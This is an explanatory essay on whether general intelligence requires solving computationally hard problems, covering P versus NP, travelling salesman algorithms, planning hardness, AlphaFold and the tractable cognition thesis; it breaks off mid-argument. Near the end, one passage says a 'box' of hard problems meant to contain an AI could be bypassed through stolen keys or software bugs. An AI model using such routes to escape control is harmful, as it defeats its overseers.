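# What capabilities general intelligence requires: computational complexity arguments and the meaning of generality

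## The question and the computer science it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a very wide range of intellectual work. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must do the work, but a loose one is enough here: a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Some argue that such a machine would have to solve problems that no computer can solve efficiently, and conclude that AGI is impossible or that AI will stay weak. Others reply that people do not solve those problems either, at least not exactly and not at every size, so a machine could match people without solving them.

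It is also unclear how much the answer matters for risk. Many worries about AI depend on narrower abilities, such as doing research that improves AI systems, and a system could have those abilities while failing at many other tasks. Judging these claims requires a little computer science, mostly computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

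### Three claims about hardness

Arguments that "intelligence is computationally hard" often run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that any program that behaved like an intelligent person would need more time or memory than a physical computer could supply. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other has a mind. There are finitely many conversations within that limit, so a finite table could list them all with a suitable next reply beside each, and a computer could converse by looking up its replies. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is still a program. Anyone who says that a machine could never pass a conversational test of intelligence therefore has to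 claim that every program that passes needs astronomical resources. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for that, and adds that present mathematics offers little hope of proving it even if it is true.

A different claim is that finding or training a mind is hard, even if running it takes little computation. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with pointing out that an efficient program could exist but take exponential resources to find, so people might never manage to write it. Training a neural network is a search of this kind, through possible settings of its numerical weights. Evolution found the human brain in about four billion years, but Aaronson notes that theorists are far from being able to calculate from first principles whether that is a reasonable time for such a search.

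The remaining claim is that hard problems limit what a mind can achieve in the world, even if that mind was easy to train and takes little compute to run. The argument that hardness makes AI weak relies on this claim, and its strength depends on how many of the things worth doing are hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suspects that few hard ones are left. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks readers what, apart from breaking codes, a fast method for a huge family of search problems would let people do that they cannot already do by other means. This is one expert's challenge and not a survey of applications, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a particular hard problem limits what a mind can achieve.

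Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, every computer on Earth may be unable to break a good cipher, but we can't infer from this whether a computer can hold a conversation.

### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a *problem* is a general question that can take inputs of any size, and an *instance* is one particular input. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. Twenty Norwegian towns with their road distances are an instance of it. The *input size*, written *n*, measures how big an instance is, such as the number of cities on the list or the number of digits in two numbers to be added. Hardness is a property of problems rather than single instances, because a program could store the answer to any one instance.

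An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. An algorithm runs in *exponential time* if each item added to the input multiplies the work. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, one more item doubles the work. By convention, researchers call polynomial-time algorithms efficient and the problems they solve tractable. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though only the second counts as efficient, and that some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. Researchers keep the convention because polynomial algorithms have so often proved usable and exponential ones have not.

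Most hardness results describe the *worst case*, the hardest instance of each size. So a problem can be very hard in the worst case even if nearly all the instances that arise in practice are easy.

### P, NP and harder problems

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

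A *reduction* is a method that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose an airline flies between some pairs of cities, and a traveller wants to know whether any round trip on its flights visits every city exactly once. Let the distance between two cities be 1 if the airline flies between them and 2 if it does not. With *n* cities, such a trip exists exactly when the shortest tour has length *n*. Anyone who could solve the travelling salesman problem quickly could therefore answer the airline question quickly.

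To show that a task is hard, one converts a problem already thought to be hard into the task. Converting the task into a hard problem doesn't show this, because people can also restate easy problems as hard ones. The reduction shows only that the task is hard on the instances it produces, which here are maps where every distance is 1 or 2.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. This makes it at least as hard as anything in NP, and researchers believe that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is *NP-complete*. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all. The best known is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The travelling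 salesman problem is also NP-complete when phrased as the yes-or-no question of whether there is a tour shorter than a given length.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try candidate solutions one after another, reusing the same memory. It also includes questions about play against an opponent, such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a board of any size. Researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than NP.

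A problem is *undecidable* if no program answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Whether a given computer program will ever stop running is undecidable, and so is whether a mathematical statement has a proof in a standard formal system. But as Aaronson recounts, Kurt Gödel observed in a 1956 letter that a machine can always determine whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by checking every string up to that length. The obstacle is then time, because at *n* = 1000 the universe would run down long before the search finished. The tasks people care about nearly always come with a limit on length, so arguments about AI that rely on undecidability usually need rechecking.

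### P versus NP is still open

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems proved several famous conjectures. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. The theorist Bill Gasarch explains why in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would make every problem in NP easy, which seems too much to hope for. He grants that neither reason is a proof. A proof is hard to find partly because three theorems, described in Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026), rule out whole families of proof techniques.

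In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a close analogue of P versus NP that concerns computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). P versus NP itself remains open, and experts disagree about how soon it will be resolved. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine, while Aaronson, quoted in Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

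Either answer might change little in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing software handles the instances people care about well.

Hardness assumptions can also turn out false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic followed with *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose algorithm an internal Claude model had discovered. Both algorithms take more than polynomial time, so they don't resolve P versus NP. But anyone who argues from hardness to a conclusion about AI should say which assumption the argument uses and whether it has been refuted.

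### The travelling salesman problem, worked through

The simplest way to find the shortest tour is to measure every tour. The starting city and the direction of travel don't affect the length, so *n* cities allow (*n* − 1)!/2 different tours, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. For 20 cities this is about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. A computer that measured a billion tours a second would need about two years for 20 cities and about ten million years for 25.

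Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. It starts from a chosen home city. For every set of other cities, and each city in it that could come last, the method records the length of the shortest route that leaves home, visits the whole set and ends at that city. For a set of one city, this is the distance from home. For a larger set, the method removes the last city, looks up the lengths already recorded for the smaller set, adds the final leg to each and keeps the shortest. Once the set contains every other city, it adds the journey home to each route and keeps the shortest. This saves work because once the computer has found the best route through Bergen, Oslo and Trondheim that ends in Oslo, it never has to consider the worse ones again.

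There are about 2ⁿ sets, up to *n* choices of last city for each, and up to *n* choices for the city before that, so the method takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, the two methods compare as follows.

| Cities | Every tour | Held–Karp |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 2 years | under half a second |
| 25 | about 10 million years | about 20 seconds |
| 40 | about 3 × 10²⁹ years | about 20 days |
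| 60 | about 2 × 10⁶³ years | about 130,000 years |

Held–Karp cuts the running time from two years to less than a second, but that time still grows exponentially. Each added city slightly more than doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only nine or ten more cities in the same time. The memory needed to store the recorded routes grows almost as fast as the running time. The new SAT algorithms do not help, because translating a tour problem into a logical formula creates too many variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ time.

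### How to test a claim that "AGI requires X"

No theorem can apply to the claim "AGI requires planning" until someone defines planning as a computational problem, by specifying the inputs and what counts as a solution. If the machine is meant to match people, it also matters whether people can do the task. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they could, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers, and they plainly cannot.

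Whether an algorithm is practical also depends on the size of the input. An exponential algorithm works well for 20 cities and is hopeless for 60, and its growth rate doesn't tell us where between those sizes a real task lies. A better growth rate can also make no practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the company's SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the improvement to begin.

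A problem's difficulty also depends on the standard of success, because relaxing it can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard even when going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. For such cases, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found polynomial-time methods in 1976 that always produce a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, as Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). A delivery firm may settle for a *heuristic*, a method that often gives good answers but carries no guarantee for every instance. Anyone arguing that AGI must solve an NP-hard problem therefore has to show that it must solve every instance exactly, rather than give a good answer most of the time.

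Finally, it matters which practical question the answer is supposed to settle. Someone responsible for a bank's encryption needs to know whether an attacker can solve particular mathematical problems at the key sizes the bank uses. Even a proof that P = NP would not settle that. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice. Someone worried that AI systems will speed up AI research needs to know whether they can write the code, run the experiments and choose the next ones well enough to help, which doesn't depend on whether they can find the shortest tour of 60 cities.

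## Testing the argument that hard problems limit AI

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but argued that hard problems would still limit them. He was arguing against the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He wrote that exponentially improving computers still cannot keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than that, and that faster computers cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. Walsh anticipated the objection that AI programs use heuristics and seldom meet the worst case. He replied that heuristics also have limits, and that a superhuman intelligence would still not solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

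In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, wrote that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can push back that boundary "need never fear for lack of work". He described intelligence as a huge collection of tasks of widely differing complexity, many of which he expected to stay out of reach of automation. He had not changed his mind by March 2025, when he said human-level AI was "three to five miracles" away, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's First CTO Says AI Is 'Three to Five Miracles' Away* (2025). *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, makes a version of the argument meant to reassure people about safety. It compares hard problems to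 the walls of a box that no intelligence can escape.

None of these writers spells out every step from hardness to weakness. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, filled in the gaps in order to test them. The reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard.
2. Anyone can solve a hard task only at small sizes.
3. So the best agent can handle sizes only slightly larger than other agents can.
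4. Solving a slightly larger size brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent has small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So intelligent AIs will change little overall.

The conclusion follows if every premise is true, but Gwern thinks that each of the premises about tasks, sizes and rewards is doubtful or false. Walsh would reject the conclusion, since he expects even limited AI to have a large effect on work and war. Someone who does believe it has to defend each premise.

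### How hard an agent's tasks are

Theorems support the claim that agents face hard tasks. One such task is planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Another is Bayesian inference, which means working out how probable various explanations are, given some evidence. A third is choosing actions when the agent sees only part of its situation, such as a robot that can't see round corners. Researchers have classified the computational complexity of all three. In the table below, "PSPACE-complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in PSPACE.

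| Task | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a plan of any length exists | PSPACE-complete |
| Deciding whether a reasonably short plan exists | NP-complete |
| Finding the most probable explanation of some evidence | NP-hard |
| Choosing the best actions over a limited time with partial observation | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with no time limit | Undecidable |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the result for limited-time decisions in 1987, and Tom Bylander proved the one for plans of any length in 1994. Planning is so hard in general partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take more than a million moves. If the plan has to be short, the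 problem is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed plan by following it.

These results cover every instance that someone could write down in a very flexible formal language. The instances a delivery robot faces are a small part of that collection and may include none of the hard ones. Hardness in general has not kept machines from doing well, either. Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022) explains that chess and Go, extended to boards of any size, are at least as hard as anything in PSPACE. Even a fast algorithm for every problem in NP would not give perfect play. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting from only the rules, learned to beat any human at both. It did so without solving either game, because it only had to play better than its opponents, who can't solve them either. Gwern notes that this is awkward for Myhrvold, who cited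 chess and Go as examples of what AI had already mastered. Mathematicians have also become an awkward example, now that AI systems prove famous conjectures.

### What extra speed buys

The argument is strongest when applied to faster computers. Suppose an AI runs a million times as fast as its rivals. If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem with *n* items, adding 20 items multiplies the work by 2²⁰, which is slightly more than a million. The AI can therefore handle only about 20 more items than its rivals in the same time. If the algorithm takes *n*² steps, the AI can handle 1,000 times as many items, because multiplying *n* by 1,000 multiplies the work by a million.

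| Running time | What a million-fold speed-up does to the largest solvable size |
|---|---|
| *n* | multiplies it by 1,000,000 |
| *n*² | multiplies it by 1,000 |
| *n*³ | multiplies it by 100 |
| 1.01ⁿ | adds about 1,400 |
| 2ⁿ | adds about 20 |

The last two rows are both exponential, yet they differ by a factor of 70, so knowing only that a task takes exponential time isn't enough to tell how much a faster machine would gain. Whether a gain counts as slight also depends on the starting point. An agent that goes from weighing 20 yes-or-no choices together to weighing 40 may become able to plan a weekend instead of a day.

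A cleverer agent might also find a better algorithm and move to a different row. Theorists long believed that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps. A faster method disproved this in October 2026, and Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a best running time of about *n*^1.962. For a list of a million numbers, the improvement is less than a factor of two even if the new method has no extra overhead, so it doesn't change what anyone can do with an ordinary list. Most of the gains that have mattered in practice came from methods that exploit features of the instances people actually need to solve.

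### How solvers handle large instances

The travelling salesman problem shows how large those gains can be. Checking every possible route through 22 cities at a billion routes a second would take about 800 years. With modern methods, an iPhone can find the best route almost instantly, says William Cook, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. In a talk announced by the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group, he rebutted a *Washington Post* report that solving the 22-city problem would take 1,000 years.

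University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how Concorde, the leading exact solver, begins by relaxing the problem. Concorde gives every link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. It allows fractions at first because computers can find the best fractional solution quickly. The values of the links at each stop must add up to 2, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. For any group of stops, the values of the links that join the group to the rest must add up to at least 2, which rules out separate loops.

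Every real tour satisfies these rules, so the length of the best fractional solution is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. Concorde then adds more rules that all tours satisfy, which raises the bound. When adding rules no longer raises it much, the solver picks a link and splits the problem into tours that use the link and tours that don't. Meanwhile, a heuristic program looks for short tours. Once the lower bound equals the length of the best tour found, that tour is provably the shortest.

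Cook and his colleagues have used this approach on tours with tens of thousands of stops. The table gives the total processor time for each tour.

| Tour solved exactly | Processor time |
|---|---|
| 383 Korean mountains | 0.88 seconds |
| 49,687 British pubs | about 250 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | about 44 years |
| 85,900 points from a chip design | about 136 years |
| 109,399 stars | about 128 days |

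The mountain tour comes from the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*. The Held–Karp method would take longer than the age of the universe for that many stops. The chip tour, which the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates to 2005 and 2006, held the record for a long time. The star tour now has a claim to be the largest, though the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* says the pub tour was much harder, with fewer than half as many stops. Processors and methods changed between these computations, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the number of stops clearly does not determine the difficulty. For the Korean bars, the researchers spent more effort on each split and needed only 2,121 subproblems, compared with 557,271 for the pubs. They could not tell whether the new strategy was better or they had been lucky.

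If a tour only has to be close to the shortest, much larger instances become manageable. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the search for a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. The best one known, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. The last gains in accuracy are the hardest to get. *Solving the Large-Scale TSP Problem in 1 h* reports that a heuristic can get within 15% of the best tour in half an hour, whereas Nagata's tour is only 44 metres shorter than the previous record.

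Planning programs have handled instances of similar scale. One approach fixes a number of steps and turns the planning question into a logical formula, with a variable for each fact and each action at each step. The formula has a solution exactly when a plan of that length exists. If it has none, the program allows more steps and tries again. Gwern quotes figures that the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen published in 2012. On an airport-traffic benchmark, Rintanen's planner proved that no 65-step plan existed, using a formula with 108 million clauses (conditions that a solution must satisfy). It then found an 85-step plan using 142 million clauses. On a satellite-scheduling benchmark, it solved a formula with 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds. Rintanen called these extreme cases and noted that planning formulas are often very large but quick to solve. A large formula can be much easier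 to solve than one with far fewer clauses.

Specialisation is another way round a general hardness result, because an algorithm written for one family of instances doesn't have to work on any others. AI systems can now write such specialised algorithms themselves. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave OpenAI's model open problems from several libraries used to test optimisation software, and instructed it to design a custom algorithm for each. *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the results for five of them. The model took 34 minutes to prove that a solution to a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables was the best possible. It took 20 minutes to do the same for a packing problem, whose best known solution had been found in 2019 by commercial software that ran for 11 hours but could not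 prove it optimal. It needed 11 minutes for a third problem, and improved the known results for a fourth without settling it. It made no progress on the fifth in two and a half hours.

An agent may also be able to change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. Theorems about how hard navigation is in general don't apply to a building redesigned to make navigation easy.

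Gwern also lists randomised algorithms among the ways round hardness, but theorists don't expect them to make NP-hard problems tractable. Most believe that any problem a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. Random choices do make many heuristics faster and simpler.

### Why AlphaFold could predict proteins

Protein folding was once a standard example of a task too computationally hard for AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Ramez Naam, one of the writers Gwern answers, argued that AI could not rapidly design better AI, and he listed some cases of folding among his examples of exponentially difficult problems.

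The hardness proofs concern a simplified model of protein folding, in which a protein is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid, and one kind repels water. The problem is to lay out the string so that as many water-repelling beads as possible sit next to each other. In 1998 one group proved that this is NP-hard on flat grids, and another proved it for three-dimensional grids. Real proteins have more kinds of amino acid and many more ways to bend, so there was little reason to expect the real problem to be easier in general.

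In November 2020 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements, as Fortnow recounts, and the company later released predictions for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold's neural network learned from the measured shapes of natural proteins, and it compares each new sequence with related sequences from other species instead of searching through all the possible shapes of a chain.

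Natural proteins are probably much easier than the general folding problem because cells need them to fold quickly and reliably. If finding the best shape for some sequence took exponentially long, the molecule would be unlikely to reach it in time to be useful, and evolution would tend to discard that sequence. The strings of beads in a hardness proof are instead built by a mathematician so that finding the best shape amounts to solving some other hard problem. This explanation also suggests that AlphaFold's success doesn't guarantee similar results for sequences unlike any that evolution has produced.

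### When small advantages add up

Suppose the best agent does solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals. The argument still needs the rewards to be small, and competition can make them large. Gwern's example comes from chess. A player's rating predicts the expected score against an opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

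The world champion Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and in 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This leaves out draws, which are common between strong players, and allowing for them makes the example stronger. If Komodo won 88% of the games, drew 12% and never lost, its expected score would still be 0.94, but it would fail to win a match only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

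A gap of 476 rating points is a large advantage, though, whereas a small gap of 35 points gives the better player an expected score of only 0.55. With no draws, a player with that smaller edge would win most of the games in a 100-game series about 82% of the time, and in a 1,000-game series more than 99.9% of the time. The edge adds up because the players meet repeatedly, one game's result doesn't affect the next, and whoever wins more games takes the whole prize. Financial trading and competition for customers can work similarly.

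On other tasks, greater intelligence can improve the result very little. If the best known traveling salesman tour of the world is within 0.0471% of the shortest possible, no intelligence can shorten it by more than that. So this part of the argument can be right about a particular task, but here it is right mainly because existing software already solves the problem almost perfectly, rather than because the problem is hard. A large advantage is possible only where present methods are still far from the best achievable result.

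Diminishing returns don't settle the matter either. Walsh pointed out that if each improvement to an AI is half as large as the one before, the total can never exceed double the starting level. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that some shrinking series still grow without limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Both are right about the mathematics, but Yampolskiy's series needs about 272 million terms to reach 20. Finding out which case is closer to reality would require measuring how quickly the returns shrink. Gwern offers brains as evidence that shrinking returns can still matter a great deal. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Even so, people, who have 113 times as many neurons as cats, have remade the planet.

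Inferring limits on all AIs from the limits of one is weak because software can be copied. An AI that did every task only as well as a competent person could still change an economy if its owner ran a million copies.

### Whether people solve hard problems

The argument also suggests that general intelligence requires solving hard problems, and people are the obvious test of that. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation and would plausibly limit brains as much as machines. Aaronson adds that robots could outdo people with imperfect heuristics, as long as these were better than the ones people inherited from evolution, and would not need to solve NP problems in general.

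Some cognitive scientists use a similar idea as a rule for theories of the mind. The tractable cognition thesis holds that human mental abilities must be computationally tractable because brains are finite. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) traces the thesis to work by Marcello Frixione in 2001 and Iris van Rooij in 2008. In its earlier form, the thesis says that any computation a theory uses to describe a mental ability must take polynomial time. A theory that has people solving an NP-hard problem in full generality would therefore be wrong about what people do.

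Van Rooij argued for a less strict version that allows exponential growth as long as it depends only on some part of the problem that stays small in everyday life. Suppose a host wants to drop at most *k* guests from a party so that no two of the remaining guests are enemies. This problem is NP-complete. But for any pair of enemies, at least one has to go, so the host can try dropping each of them in turn, then do the same with another pair, stopping after *k* drops. This gives at most 2ᵏ combinations to check, however long the guest list is. Dropping up to 10 guests from a list of 1,000 means checking at most 1,024 combinations.

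The host can also shrink the problem before starting. Anyone with more than *k* enemies must go, since keeping that person would mean dropping all their enemies. Once those guests are gone, a solution can exist only if at most *k*² pairs of enemies remain. Theorists have proved that every problem with this kind of algorithm can be shrunk to a core whose size depends only on *k*. Besold and Robere compare this to experiments in which people solve complicated problems by first reducing them to simpler ones with the same answer. They propose that the problems posed by AI models of cognitive abilities should also be shrinkable in this way.

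The thesis is an assumption about how to build theories, and no experiment has established it for thought in general. But it is hard to reject without supposing that brains can do something no efficient computer can. If people can hold a conversation or plan a holiday, the versions of those tasks they manage must be feasible for a brain, even if the most general forms are provably infeasible. It doesn't follow that a machine could learn to do the same from data in a feasible time, and van Rooij and colleagues deny this in their Ingenia theorem.

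Aaronson considers two ways in which people might still do something that computers can't do efficiently. Skills such as painting or writing poetry might be unrelated to the problems that complexity theorists study, or people might be unusually good at special cases of hard problems that have some high-level pattern. His example of the second is that anyone can see at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. When the problem is written as a logical formula, the usual satisfiability programs try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, because they don't detect the overall reason why none can work. This is a weakness of particular algorithms, and Aaronson says that anyone who uses it to argue that people can outdo computers would have to explain why no efficient program could ever detect such patterns. He also suggested that people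 might keep an edge in designing faster algorithms, but Claude's discovery of a faster algorithm for satisfiability counts against this.

### Where hardness still limits what anyone can do

Walsh was right that some problems are hard even to solve approximately. The airline example from the previous section, with its *n* cities, shows why if we raise the distance between cities without a direct flight from 2 to 100*n*. The shortest tour still has length *n* if a round trip on the airline's flights exists, but otherwise every tour is longer than 100*n*. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the shortest tour could therefore determine whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any fixed factor. It fails when going through a third city is never a shortcut, as on ordinary maps, which is why the approximation methods for those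 maps can exist.

For other problems, theorists know exactly where approximation becomes NP-hard. One example is satisfiability for formulas in which every clause mentions three different variables. Setting each variable by flipping a coin makes a given clause true with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight ways to set its variables makes it false. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the clauses is NP-hard, even when some setting makes all of them true. This supports Walsh's claim about the limits of heuristics. It is again a worst-case result, though, and practical programs often satisfy every clause in formulas far too large to check by hand.

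Bayesian inference is a more important case, because many psychologists use it to model human thought. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation does not make these models tractable. Besold and Robere report that finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is NP-hard and stays intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. A more promising reply to the hardness result is that people face a restricted range of situations, in which inference is feasible. Anyone who models the mind or designs an AI system in this way has to say which features of everyday situations keep the computation small.

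Exact solvers can fail as well. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed maps on which a solver needs exponentially many of the rules that exclude separate loops. Concorde's running time on these maps grows exponentially, even though its first lower bound is already very close to the optimal tour length. These maps are artificial, but some practical problems are also hard to solve exactly. In vehicle routing, several trucks with limited space share the deliveries from one depot. CVRPLib, a library of benchmark problems, lists a widely used set of 100 instances with at most 1,000 customers each. For 39 of them, there is still no proof that the best known solution is optimal. The library's maintainers think that most of those solutions are probably optimal anyway, and a delivery company can use them without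 a proof.

Yampolskiy answered Walsh on complexity with the good point that an AI doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. He also suggested, much less convincingly, that quantum computers, or machines beyond any known model of computation, might avoid the limits altogether. Nobody knows how to build the second kind of machine, and Aaronson, in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, writes that the known quantum speed-ups for optimisation tend to be modest, specialised or speculative. The best-known quantum search method reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(*n*/2), which doubles the problem size one can handle but leaves the growth exponential.

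Cryptography is the clearest case of problems that are hard in practice. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in. In one, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so good heuristics would solve nearly everything that comes up. In another, Cryptomania, people can exchange secret messages over public channels, which requires problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Fortnow reports that most experts think we live in Cryptomania. He adds that in practice we have moved towards a mixture of the two, in which software solves many of the NP-complete problems people care about while codes mostly remain secure.

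Codes resist the methods that work on tours because their designers choose the instances. A key comes from random numbers, so it has no pattern left by evolution or geography for a program to learn. Approximation doesn't help either, because a nearly correct key is useless. But an attacker can avoid solving the underlying mathematics. Gwern lists ways intelligence agencies have done this to read protected messages, such as intercepting computers in the post, exploiting software bugs and stealing keys. A box for AI built from hard problems, as Pebblebed's essay proposes, would have the same weakness, because it would hold only a system with no other way to get the key.

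## Checking the proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

Finding the program for a human-like mind might take too much computation, even if running it takes little. Aaronson credited Kalai with pointing out this possibility, and a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij set out to prove it for machine learning. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), argues that no feasible method could learn human-like behaviour from examples of it. Their standard for success is so low that, if the proof applied to human behaviour, heuristics could not meet it either.

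### The learning problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data. Each piece of data pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. A situation is a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour is a shorter string of fixed length. The pairs come from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each situation arises and what people do in it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the subset that a person might show in situation *s*.

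The engineer's task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to use samples from *D* to find a program *A*, at most *K* digits long, that meets this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them in each situation, random picking succeeds 25% of the time. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time is good enough. The training method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(*n*), which may be as small as the margin.

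*K* is the memory available for the program. Every candidate program in the proof runs in polynomial time, so any hardness comes from finding the program, not running it. The result is therefore compatible with the tractable cognition thesis. The proof also assumes that human thought is a form of computation and gives Dr Ingenia several advantages over real developers.

| Dr Ingenia | A real developer |
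|---|---|
| Draws random, unbiased samples of behaviour | Often uses text and images taken from the internet without their context |
| Has data without errors | Often doesn't know who did what, or in which exact situation |
| Can use any method, including ones not yet invented | Has only the methods that exist |
| Has to beat chance slightly, and only some of the time | Needs a system that works reliably |
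| Knows that a good enough program exists | Has no such guarantee |

### How a fast learner would lead to a contradiction

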